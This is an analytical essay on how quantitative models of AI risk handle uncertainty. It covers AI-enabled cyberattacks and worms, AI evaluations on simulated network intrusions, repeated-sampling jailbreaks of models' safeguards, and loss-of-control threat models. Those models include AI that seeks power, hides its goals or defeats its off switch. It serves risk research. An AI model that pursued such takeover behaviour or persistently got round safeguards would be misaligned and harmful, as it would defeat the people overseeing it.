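Using a fixed score hides a lot of doubt about what the best systems could do. For BountyBench, Murray and colleagues ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. The best system they knew of had solved five, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the total past 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks. They call the procedure imperfect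 and note that the public results they used were probably out of date.

Anyone who replaces the fixed score with a distribution will have to decide whether it represents uncertainty about a value all attackers share or differences between attackers. Suppose expected annual damage is $100 million if every attacker uses a weaker AI system and $500 million if every attacker uses a stronger one. If they all use the same system, and the modeller gives each possibility a 50% chance, then one draw per run is correct and the results should show both values. If half of the attackers use each system, expected damage is $300 million and the choice of system adds no uncertainty. A single draw per run would still produce $100 million and $500 million. This would be the opposite of the redrawing error, because it would treat a known difference between attackers as uncertainty about the total.

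SaferAI's network treats the two benchmark scores as independent inputs. If a user gave each its own distribution, the program would draw the AI system's skill twice and often pair a high score on one benchmark with a low score on the other. It would be better to draw the system first and then look up or estimate both of its scores.

### Ranges that change the average

The models estimate that the best AI systems of October 2025 increased expected damage for seven of the nine types of attack and decreased it for the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large firms. Murray and colleagues give two explanations for the decreases. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down, and they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which describes attacks without AI.

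The width of a range can change the average because distributions for quantities are often lopsided. Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is two thirds of the most likely value plus a sixth each of the minimum and maximum. If an attacker most likely makes 10 attempts a year, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 100, the mean is 23.5. If the minimum is 5 and the maximum is 20, the mean falls to 10.8. A simulated expert who is simply more confident than the people who set the baseline can therefore appear to predict that AI will halve the number of attempts. Because the model multiplies its factors, a few such changes could turn an increase in risk into a decrease.

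The simulated experts may also share errors, since they are all the same AI model playing different roles. In the ransomware model that human experts also assessed, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk from AI, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

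It is not known which group is closer to the truth, and this fixed unknown applies to all the simulated models. Neither group's spread includes this uncertainty. SaferAI could put both groups into the ransomware model and have the program pick one at the start of each run, as it already picks an expert. The comparison is at least a reason to distrust the narrow ranges in the other eight models.

### Worms that destroy data

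*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) is about programs that copy themselves from computer to computer and destroy data. Halstead and Righetti, researchers at the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimate that the best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. Both spread in 2017 using powerful exploits that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. The researchers ask what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write comparable exploits after three months of full-time work.

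Whether AI provides this ability is the most important fixed unknown in the analysis. Halstead and Righetti give one set of results for a world in which AI improves no further and another for a world in which it provides the ability. Because they don't draw the ability at random, it can't be redrawn for every attack, and readers can apply their own probability to each world. Anyone who extended the analysis to several years would have to calculate each world's results separately and combine them only at the end.

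Within each world, the model sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. The calculation is:

```
p for each class    = capability × willingness
chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)(1 − p4)(1 − p5)
expected damage     = chance of an attack × damage
```

Capability is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the class could launch such a worm. For simplicity, Halstead and Righetti assume that either every member of a class can launch one or none can. Willingness is the probability that at least one member would want to launch one.

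Capability is therefore a shared unknown within each class. This has a large effect, because the class of moderately skilled hackers contains an estimated 10,000 to 100,000 people. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they can launch a worm. If the program draws once for the whole class, nobody in it can launch one in 99% of runs. If the program drew separately for each of 10,000 hackers, some of them would almost certainly be able to in any given run.

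The assumption of equal ability fits the second world less well, since by definition only a quarter of the moderately skilled hackers there can write the exploits. If one hacker is willing to release a worm, there is a 25% chance that he can write the exploit. If ten are willing, the chance that at least one can is 94%, assuming willingness and skill are unrelated. A survey respondent who entered 25% as the capability of the class would get 25% however many hackers were willing. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, it might have been better to include the number of actors in each class as a separate parameter.

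The formula also treats the classes as independent, although each class can by definition do anything a less skilled one can. This probably matters less. Suppose four classes, in order of increasing skill, have a 20%, 40%, 80% and 100% chance of being capable, and a 50%, 30%, 10% and 2% chance of containing someone willing. The formula gives a 29% chance of at least one attack. Drawing one difficulty level and checking which classes can meet it gives 27%.

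The model counts only the first major worm of the year. Halstead and Righetti explain that a first attack could lead companies to improve their security or inspire imitators, and they did not want to guess which effect would be stronger. Counting only the first worm avoids having to decide how repeated attacks depend on each other, but it also leaves out years with several worms, in which shared unknowns matter most.

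Halstead and Righetti assume a range of $10 billion to $100 billion for the cost of the first worm. Part of that range presumably reflects chance differences between worms. WannaCry, for instance, contained an accidental "kill switch" that stopped it after seven hours. The rest reflects ignorance about what a typical worm would cost today. If the whole range is ignorance, a 12% annual chance of an attack gives expected annual damage of anywhere from $1.2 billion to $12 billion. If the whole range is chance, it gives a single figure, about $4.8 billion for a lognormal distribution. The chance of a worm and the possible costs are the same in both cases, so the distinction affects only the range around the expected damage.

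### Asking for the probability of a bad year

Halstead and Righetti also asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters directly for the probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. The median expert put it at 41% if AI provided the ability to write the exploits, 3.5 times the estimate without further AI progress. The median forecaster put it at 15% under the same condition, three times the estimate without further progress.

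These answers are about the harm that actually occurs in a year, so they include both chance and ignorance. SaferAI's results contain nothing equivalent. But a direct answer doesn't show what the respondent believed about attackers' abilities, or how much her probability would change if she learned more. The spread between respondents measures disagreement, which is different from both chance and one person's ignorance.

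Respondents also gave probabilities for different levels of total damage. The median expert put the chance of between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in damage in a year, without further AI progress, at about 0.1%. If we take $3 trillion as a middle value, that outcome alone adds about $3 billion to expected annual damage. Halstead and Righetti consider the total expected annual damage without further AI progress, $15 billion for the median expert and $10 billion for the median forecaster, implausibly high compared with past losses. A reader given only an expected value could not tell how much of it came from such extreme outcomes.

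The survey had only 17 to 21 people in each round, and it took place before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model that is much better at writing exploits than its predecessors. Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that a freely available model like this, without safeguards, would provide the ability they describe. If it did, the second set of results would be the relevant one, but the Monte Carlo model would still combine its inputs in the same way.

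### The same questions for biological attacks

Righetti has made similar estimates for bioterrorism. Murray and colleagues report an example of the questions involved: how much more likely would an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist become if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza?

The answer depends on what the ten percentage points mean. Suppose five people with this training try to make a pathogen, and none of them could do it without AI. If AI enables one student in ten, and these five are like a random sample, there is a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. If there is instead a 10% chance that AI's help is good enough for all five to succeed outside a supervised laboratory, and otherwise none do, the chance of at least one success is 10%. An experiment with students can measure how much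 people differ, but whether its results hold for terrorists working in secret is a fixed unknown that affects all of them.

According to Murray and colleagues, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) multiply the probability that a dangerous capability exists by the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that the misuse causes harm. The capability's existence appears only once in the formula, so a model of one scenario cannot redraw it. But an analyst who combined several scenarios that need the same capability would have to use the same draw in all of them.

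| Model and input | Does one value apply to every attack? | How often is it drawn? | What does the spread represent? | What would the other treatment change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues: attackers, attempts and damage | Yes, since experts estimate averages | Once per run | Ignorance about expected annual damage | Redrawing for each attacker or attack would remove most of the spread |
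| Murray and colleagues: success at each step | Yes, and several steps may depend on the same unknown | Once per run, separately for each step | Ignorance about expected annual damage | A shared draw would widen the range and usually raise the average |
| Murray and colleagues: benchmark score | Yes if all attackers use one system, no if they use several | Never in the published results, which fix it | Nothing, because the score is fixed | A distribution would add uncertainty about one system, but a mixture should be averaged within each run |
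| Halstead and Righetti: capability of a class | Yes, by assumption | The formula uses one value per class | Ignorance about expected damage from the first worm | Separate capabilities for each hacker would make an attack much more likely |
| Halstead and Righetti: direct forecasts | Respondents decide for themselves | No program draws it | Disagreement between respondents, each of whom combines chance and ignorance | Separate questions would show how much better information could change a forecast |

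## How published models of losing control of AI draw their inputs

Models of losing control of AI usually describe a single event that either happens by some date or doesn't. Models like this have no loop over attacks, so they can't redraw an input for each attack. But the same unknown often appears in several parts of the calculation, and a program may draw it separately in each part.

### Six threats and seventeen barriers

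The June 2026 preprint on losing human control of AI, which has not gone through peer review, estimates the chance that people lose control by 2070. It starts from a bowtie, a diagram with threats on the left, the event to avoid in the middle and its consequences on the right. The six threats are an AI system that rapidly improves itself, one that seeks power, one that hides its real goals until it can act on them, one whose values people can no longer correct, one that defeats its off switch, and one that people use as a weapon. Each threat has two or three barriers in front of it, such as running the system in a closed environment.

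```
risk from one threat = chance of the threat × failure rate of each of its barriers
total risk           = sum of the risks from the six threats
```

Each probability and failure rate has a triangular distribution, set by its lowest, most likely and highest values. For rapid self-improvement, these are 10%, 15% and 20%. In each of 1,000 runs, the program draws a value for every input and calculates the total. The median total is 12.8%, and 90% of the totals fall between 11.3% and 14.4%.

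Alignment techniques and limits on computing power are each barriers against three threats, and international governance and the monitoring of AI systems are each barriers against two. The authors write that each run "sampled independent random values" and that they modelled no correlation between barriers. Their appendix lists these barriers in a separate row for each threat, with the same range each time. In a single run, alignment techniques can therefore fail 37% of the time against one threat and 53% of the time against another. If the rows describe the same techniques, the model redraws a single unknown failure rate for each threat.

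The ranges in the appendix are enough to work out how much difference it makes:

| How the program draws the inputs | 5th to 95th percentile of the total risk |
|---|---|
| Published result | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| Separate draw for every row | 11.1% to 14.8% |
| One draw for each barrier that appears more than once | 10.7% to 15.2% |
| One unknown that moves every input together | 6.4% to 23.5% |

Drawing each repeated barrier only once widens the range by about a fifth. It leaves the average at 12.9%, because no barrier appears twice in front of the same threat. The published range is slightly narrower than separate draws should give, and sampling error from 1,000 runs can't explain the gap. Shared draws would have made the range wider, so it almost certainly didn't come from them.

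The same barrier may have different failure rates against different systems. Alignment techniques that stop a system from hiding its goals could still fail against a system that rewrites itself. In that case, the right answer lies between the second and third rows, and the choice hardly matters. In their sensitivity test, however, the authors move the three rows for alignment techniques together from the lowest value to the highest.

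### Why the range is so narrow

The narrow range comes mostly from averaging across threats. The risk from any one threat has a standard deviation of about 20% of its mean. With separate draws, high values for some threats offset low values for others, so the standard deviation of the total is 9% of its mean. Even if every barrier's range were twice as wide, the total would usually stay between about 10% and 16%.

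The authors' sensitivity test gives a risk of 8.2% when the chances of all six threats are set to their lowest values, and 17.9% when they are all set to their highest. These are bounds, so they should be further apart than the 5th and 95th percentiles. But if a single unknown moved the six chances together, and the barriers were held at their most likely values, the 5th to 95th percentile range would be 9.6% to 16.4%. That is more than twice as wide as the published range, even though it leaves out uncertainty about the barriers. With separate draws, the chance that all six threats land in their highest 5% is one in 64 million.

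The threats are probably related. An AI system that seeks power has a reason to resist being switched off and to hide its goals, so evidence that AI systems seek power should raise several of the six chances. Some inputs also rest on the same published estimate. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones. The preprint's appendix cites that figure to support five inputs: the chance that a system hides its goals, the failure rate of training it to accept correction, and the three rows for alignment techniques. If Carlsmith's 40% is too low, all five are likely to be too low. The same problem arises in nuclear risk analysis when the failure rates of several pumps are estimated from the same data.

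The last row of the table shows the extreme case, where one unknown, such as how hard AI is to control, sets every threat and barrier to the same percentile. The average rises only to about 13.6%, but the 95th percentile rises to 23.5%. This perfect link between the inputs isn't believable, because international governance might work well in a world where monitoring fails. But the published range is calculated as if the inputs were independent, which is at least as hard to believe.

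The authors take the narrow range as a sign of consistency and of robustness under the model's assumptions. They contrast it with a survey in which estimates of the risk ran from 10% to 80%. However, the runs agree mostly because the model draws 23 inputs separately and combines them, so their agreement is not evidence that the answer is close to the truth. The authors warn that barriers may fail together and that the model could underestimate this. They also connect the slightly longer upper tail of their results with such failures, but their program doesn't simulate any, and multiplying independent uncertain numbers produces a longer upper tail even without them.

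The authors write in the preprint that the barriers prevent loss of control in about 87% of simulations, but no run simulates a loss of control or a narrow escape. Each run only calculates a probability of losing control, and nearly all of those probabilities are close to 13%.

They also give an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, which they describe as the severity if people lose control, and they conclude that the barriers against the consequences mostly work. But their formula multiplies each consequence by the chance that people lose control. Without that factor, their inputs give a score of about 14, which is above the scale's maximum because they add up six consequences. The range around the published score, 1.75 to 1.96, is also half as wide in relative terms as the range for the chance of losing control. Multiplying that chance by other independent uncertain numbers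 can't narrow the relative range, so the program seems to have held the chance fixed when it calculated the severities.

### A chain of six premises

Other simulations start from Carlsmith's report. He broke the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the ones before. Multiplying their probabilities gave about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%.

Bates adapted the chain for a contest about the risk once somebody has invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Bates therefore dropped Carlsmith's first premise, that such AI becomes possible, and added a premise that nobody deliberately gives the system a catastrophic task, to separate accidents from misuse. Forty-two readers of online forums that discuss AI risk then gave a probability for each premise, and 14 of them described themselves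 as at least marginally expert.

| Premise, assuming those above it | Average of all respondents | Average of experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
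| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six | 18.7% | 29.6% |

When the survey asked for the overall risk directly, the averages were higher, at 23.2% for all respondents and 39.1% for experts. Yet the essay's headline figure is 1.6%, and Bates argues that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

The lower figures come from a simulation with 5,000 runs. For each run, the program picks a respondent at random for each of the six premises separately, then multiplies their answers. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations. Each premise keeps one value throughout a run, but the six values can come from different respondents, whereas SaferAI's cyber models keep each respondent's answers together.

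Splitting up the answers causes a problem because they are conditional. When a respondent says how likely AGI is to disempower humanity, she assumes the earlier premises have come true in the way she imagines. Her six answers multiply to give her overall estimate, but multiplying one of them by five from other people may give an estimate for a future that none of these people believes in.

### Keeping each respondent's answers together

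In the online discussion of the essay, one reader imagined two forecasters, an optimist who gives every premise a 10% chance and a pessimist who gives every premise 99%. The optimist's overall estimate is one in a million and the pessimist's is 94%, so someone who trusts them equally should estimate 47%. If a program instead picks one of the two separately for each premise, the average is 2.6%. Drawing a shared unknown separately for each barrier has the same effect. Here, the shared unknown is which forecaster understands AI better.

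Mixing the answers also understates the value of finding out which premises hold, which Bates wants funders to spend more on. Suppose the first premise turns out to be true. That is much more likely if the pessimist is right, so the chance of catastrophe should rise from 47% to 86%. In the mixed version it rises from 2.6% to 4.8%, because evidence against the optimist's answer on one premise doesn't count against the optimist's other five answers.

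Mixing different forecasters' answers can overstate or understate the risk, depending on how the model is structured. Some of Carlsmith's critics reverse his chain of conditions and assume a catastrophe unless several things go right. Suppose six safeguards all have to work, and half the forecasters give every safeguard a 10% chance of working while the other half give every safeguard 99%. The risk of catastrophe is 53% if each forecaster's answers are kept together, but 97% if they are mixed.

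Real respondents disagree less neatly than these two, but their low answers do tend to come from the same people. Five people gave exactly one probability below 10%, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four. If low answers were scattered at random, we would expect fewer than one of the 42 respondents to give three or more. Ten people gave at least one, so if each run used a single respondent's answers, 24% of runs would contain a low answer. Mixing answers from different respondents raises that share to about 38%. One low answer usually brings the total down to about 3% or less, so mixing creates some of the low-risk runs behind the essay's main conclusion.

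A reader suggested comparing the mixed runs with the overall estimates that follow from each respondent's own six answers. The comparison gave these results:

| | Simple average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers from different respondents mixed | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Missing answers affect the two rows slightly differently, but this can't explain much of the gap. Mixing the answers nearly halves the simple average. It also makes the simulation unnecessary for anyone who only wants that average, because when a program picks every answer independently, the average of the products approaches the product of the averages. Another reader suggested multiplying the six simple averages, which gives 9.7% and confirms this.

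Bates lists dependence between the premises as a serious weakness, and calls the method "incredibly brittle" to it. The essay's example is a world in which researchers create AGI by copying a human brain, which would affect both when it arrives and how hard it is to align. Mixing may be defensible if some respondents are gloomy and push all their answers up. The clustering then reflects their temperament rather than anything about AI, and a modeller might want to remove it, in which case 9.6% would be the better average. But if the answers cluster because respondents have different views of how AI works, only one of which can be right, each respondent's answers should stay together. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and the survey can't separate them.

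### Which average to use

The choice of average affects the estimate more than the mixing does. In both rows of the table, the simple average is six to eight times as high as the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate the geometric mean, the modeller converts the n probabilities into odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root. A few very low values can greatly reduce the result. Leaving out the lowest and highest tenths of the answers to each premise raised the essay's estimate from 1.6% to about 7%.

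There are good reasons to use this average to combine forecasts. One reader pointed to two large empirical comparisons in which it did better than both the simple average and the median. It gives weight to confident answers, which may help when the forecasters have all considered the same evidence. But the same reader recommended the simple average for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

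Bates treats the runs as worlds that people might be living in, some with low risk and some with high risk. On that reading, only the simple average is correct, because the chance of catastrophe is the average of the chances in each world, weighted by how likely each world is. In the essay, about 5% of runs have a risk of 50% or more. Those runs alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6%.

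A bet from the discussion illustrates the same point. A player wins only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Her chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so she should put it at 25%. If she used the geometric mean of the odds instead, she would put it at 9%. She would then turn down a bet that pays $80 if she wins and loses her $20 otherwise, even though it is worth $5 to her on average.

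The alternative is to treat the runs as opinions. The geometric mean could then be a sensible way to combine them, but their spread would show how much people disagree, not how likely the world is to be a low-risk one. Two respondents might both answer 50% for different reasons. One thinks that success depends on luck and that no amount of research would change the odds. The other thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible and doesn't know which. The survey records the same number for both, although the first respondent is describing chance and the second ignorance. Bates acknowledges that respondents could not enter a distribution, and that some had two separate peaks in mind.

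This also affects Bates's advice to funders, which is to prepare one strategy for a low-risk world and another for a high-risk one, and to work out which applies. That is a good plan if most people think like the second respondent. If they think like the first, there is no fact about which world we are in, and funders would do better to look for ways to improve the odds.

### Separating opinions from outcomes

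The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project built a model of Carlsmith's premises that is meant to keep these two things apart. It runs in Analytica, a program for laying out calculations as diagrams. The model uses one distribution for the outcome and a second for the variation between experts, since one expert may put a premise at 15% and another at 80%. This resembles two-loop sampling, where the outer loop draws opinions and the inner loop draws events. For a single event, the two levels together give the simple average of the opinions. The outer level shows how much the answer depends on which expert one believes, provided that each draw takes all the premises from the same expert.

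The project's members also tried to include a general distrust of arguments like Carlsmith's. Some people can't find a flaw in any particular premise but have seen many abstract, many-step arguments fail in unexpected ways. Participants in a workshop on the model suggested giving this outside view the same weight as the chain of premises. If the chain gives a 20% risk and the outside view gives 1%, the average is 10.5%.

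This kind of doubt applies to the argument as a whole, so a program should draw once per run whether to use the chain or the outside view. A modeller who instead allowed for the doubt by halving the probability of each of the six premises would divide the risk by 64.

Workshop participants also found a difficulty in the premises themselves. To estimate how likely misaligned AI is to cause great damage, they had to average over very different situations. In some, careful developers already have aligned systems that can help with defence. In others, a dangerous system appears without warning, or every system is misaligned but progress is slow. The situation also affects whether the damage grows into a takeover. A program could draw the situation first, then use probabilities that fit it for all the later premises. Experts would find these probabilities easier to estimate than one average over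 all situations.

### A race between catastrophe and alignment

Bates entered a second essay, on the structure of such models, in a later contest. Carlsmith's chain leaves out the possibility that researchers solve alignment before a catastrophe happens, and the model in Bates's second essay adds it. Each run calculates when an AI catastrophe would occur, when researchers would solve alignment, and when an unrelated disaster would strike, then checks which comes first. With this change, the estimated risk of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI falls from 9.8% to 6.7%.

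The follow-up model has no yearly hazard of losing control. It keeps the probability of each premise fixed at its average and draws dates from the survey once per run. Redrawing a hazard of AI catastrophe every year greatly changes long-run risks, but it can't explain any of the fall from 9.8% to 6.7%.

But the dates have the same problem as the premises, because the program draws each one separately from all the answers. Suppose half the respondents expect fast progress, with a catastrophe in 2040 and a solution to alignment in 2045, while the other half expect 2070 and 2075. In a quarter of runs, the program pairs the 2045 solution with the 2070 catastrophe, so alignment is solved in time, which no respondent expected. The pace of AI progress is an unknown that affects both dates, but separate draws let it be fast for alignment research and slow for everything else in the same run.

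About a fifth of survey respondents put the solution to alignment before the catastrophe. If each run used one person's dates, alignment would be solved first in about a fifth of runs, which would reduce the risk from 9.8% to about 7.8%. The remaining reduction, about one percentage point, must come from unrelated disasters that happen first and from pairing different people's dates. By this rough estimate, most of the reduction would probably remain if each run used one person's answers.

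The assumption that solving alignment removes the risk entirely may matter more, and so may the link between when AGI is invented and when alignment is solved. In one test, inventing AGI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halves the risk because researchers have longer to prepare. That result would be too optimistic if they can only solve alignment by studying advanced systems, since delaying AGI would then delay the solution too.

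A modeller who converts one of these totals into a yearly risk, for example by turning the preprint's 12.8% by 2070 into about 0.3% a year, should use the same figure for every year of a run.

| Model and input | How often is it drawn? | What would the other treatment change? |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 preprint: chances of the six threats | Once per run, separately for each threat | Moving them together would more than double the width of the range |
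| 2026 preprint: barriers that guard against several threats | Separately for each threat they guard against | One draw per barrier would widen the range by about a fifth and leave the average unchanged |
| Bates: probability of each premise | Once per run, from a respondent picked anew for each premise | Keeping each respondent's answers together would raise the simple average from 9.6% to 17.3% |
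| Follow-up model: probability of each premise | Never, because it stays fixed at the average | Drawing it would show how uncertain the 6.7% is |
| Follow-up model: dates of catastrophe and alignment | Once per run, separately for each date | Taking both dates from one respondent would probably leave most of the reduction in place |

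## What repeated tests of AI systems show about which inputs are fixed

Several of the invented examples above treat an AI system's ability to carry out an attack step as a yes-or-no fact, whereas SaferAI asks its experts for success rates. Testers can check which description fits by giving one system the same task several times. If it always succeeds or always fails, a yes-or-no answer is good enough. If the results are mixed, the modeller needs a success rate, which she often has to estimate from only a handful of attempts.

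### Ten attacks on one network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

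The model, the network and the limit on computing were the same in all ten attempts, so the outcomes differed by chance, and saying only that the model can or can't succeed doesn't describe the result. A language model generates its words partly at random, so one attempt can follow an approach that doesn't come up in another.

The success rate behind these attempts is a fixed unknown. Suppose an analyst starts by treating every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After three successes and seven failures, her distribution for the rate is Beta(4,8):

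```
mean               = 4 / 12                = 33%
variance           = (4 × 8) / (12² × 13)  = 0.0171
standard deviation = √0.0171               = 13 percentage points
```

Now suppose that criminals make 100 further attempts with the same model on similar networks. The expected number of successes is 33 wherever the program draws the rate, but the variance formula from earlier gives very different spreads:

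```
one rate for all 100 attempts:  √(100 × 0.222 + 9,900 × 0.0171) = 14
a new rate for each attempt:    √(100 × 0.222)                  = 5
```

With one rate, the chance of 50 or more successes is 13%. With redrawing, it is about one in 2,400.

The input varies because of both chance and uncertainty about the rate, and the share due to each depends on the number of attempts. For a single attempt, chance accounts for 92% of the variance, so knowing the rate exactly would help the analyst little. Uncertainty about the rate accounts for 89% of the variance in the total of 100 attempts.

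### Later results

By May, AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder had earlier reported 2 of 10, but the difference could be luck.

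AISI then built harder networks. The toughest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs. The estimates below start from the same uniform distribution as before:

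| Network | Model | Successes | Mean success rate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 33% | 14% to 56% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 58% | 35% to 80% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 33% | 14% to 56% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 92% | 78% to 99.6% |
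| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 93% | 79% to 99.6% |

Given these numbers, there is a 90% chance that the newer version of Mythos Preview really is better at The Last Ones than the April version. A program that drew one success rate for "Claude Mythos Preview" and used it for a whole year would probably hold fixed a rate that changed within weeks.

It is reasonable to say that the Astra models can succeed on Zero Energy and that GPT-5.6 Sol can't. But Sol had done better than any other model on The Last Ones a few months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The ability to take over a company network therefore depends on the network as well as the model. Success rates in the middle of the range seem most likely when a model's skill roughly matches the difficulty of the target.

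Success rates also depend on the computing budget. AISI has six shorter exercises that would each take a human expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues more generally that a single score doesn't show how much computing the testers allowed. A model of AI harm should therefore use the success rate at the budget that attackers are likely to have.

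A success rate for a whole attack also doesn't show why the other attempts failed. Mythos Preview's 3 out of 10 could come from a 96% chance of success at each of the 32 steps, or from 31 certain steps and one that works 30% of the time. If a human completed the hardest step for the model, its success rate would rise to 100% in the second case but only to 31% in the first. Records of where each attempt stopped would help distinguish these cases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes how GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger model up to step 11 and then stalled. But AISI cautions that such records don't show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or can't keep a long operation going.

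### Problems that stay unsolved after thousands of attempts

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. Based on the April results for Mythos Preview, the chance that ten further attempts all fail is 5.5% if they share one unknown success rate and 1.7% if the program draws a new rate for each attempt. In a simulation, retrying is cheap, with GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy at $168. A real company might notice the first attempt and make the second one harder.

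In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models problems in mathematics and programming, generated up to 10,000 independent answers to each, and counted the problems with at least one correct answer. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000.

That is a 300-fold improvement, but far less than the average success rate suggests. If every problem had a 0.02% success rate, 10,000 attempts would solve 86% of them. The successes must have been concentrated in a small share of the problems, with rates close to zero for most of the rest. A program that redrew each problem's difficulty at every retry would also wrongly predict 86%.

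The Pythia family of models solved none of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts, so for practical purposes they can't solve them. But Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem with unlimited attempts. On this view, saying a model can't solve a problem means its success rate is too low to matter to anyone with a realistic budget. If we start with a uniform distribution over the success rate, 10,000 failures at one problem leave a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.03%. A rate that low might still matter to an attacker who could make a million attempts.

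*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the pattern. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. This held for each of the 128 mathematics problems tested. The average failure rate across the problems falls much more slowly, as a power of k, because a few very hard problems account for nearly all the remaining failures.

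If every problem has a 50% success rate, the share still unsolved after 100 attempts is less than one in 10³⁰. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the share unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or about 1% after 100 attempts. The average success rate for a single attempt is 50% in both cases. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the slow decline depends on how many problems have success rates near zero. If the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). They also prove the converse under mild conditions.

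They found similar distributions for attempts to get Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini to answer harmful requests. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Attackers got past its safeguards on all 159 requests within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the rise in the average success rate. A safeguard that blocks 99% of single attempts may therefore hardly stop a persistent attacker if the remaining 1% is spread over all requests, but stop them almost completely if it is concentrated in a few.

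### Separating differences between tasks from luck

A benchmark average combines the differences between tasks with the luck of each attempt. Here are three invented benchmarks on which a model has the same average:

| Success rates of the tasks | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 10 | Solved within 100 | Share of variance between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for every task | 20% | 89% | practically 100% | 0% |
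| Spread widely, with many near zero (Beta(0.5,2)) | 20% | 61% | 87% | 29% |
| 100% for one task in five, otherwise zero | 20% | 20% | 20% | 100% |

One attempt per task can't separate these cases, because a set of passes and failures with an average of 20% has a variance of 0.16 in all of them. Repeated attempts can. If p is a task's success rate and n is the number of attempts at each task, then:

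```
variance of one result       = variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p)
variance of the task scores  = variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p) / n
```

The tester estimates the second term from how much the results vary within each task and subtracts it from the variance of the task scores, just as O'Hagan and colleagues remove the noise of the inner loop. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of 70 tasks and succeeds in half of the 350 attempts. If every task has a 50% success rate, luck alone gives the task scores a variance of about 0.05, and the subtraction brings it to about zero. If the model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, the variance is 0.25, and all of it remains after the subtraction because no task has mixed results.

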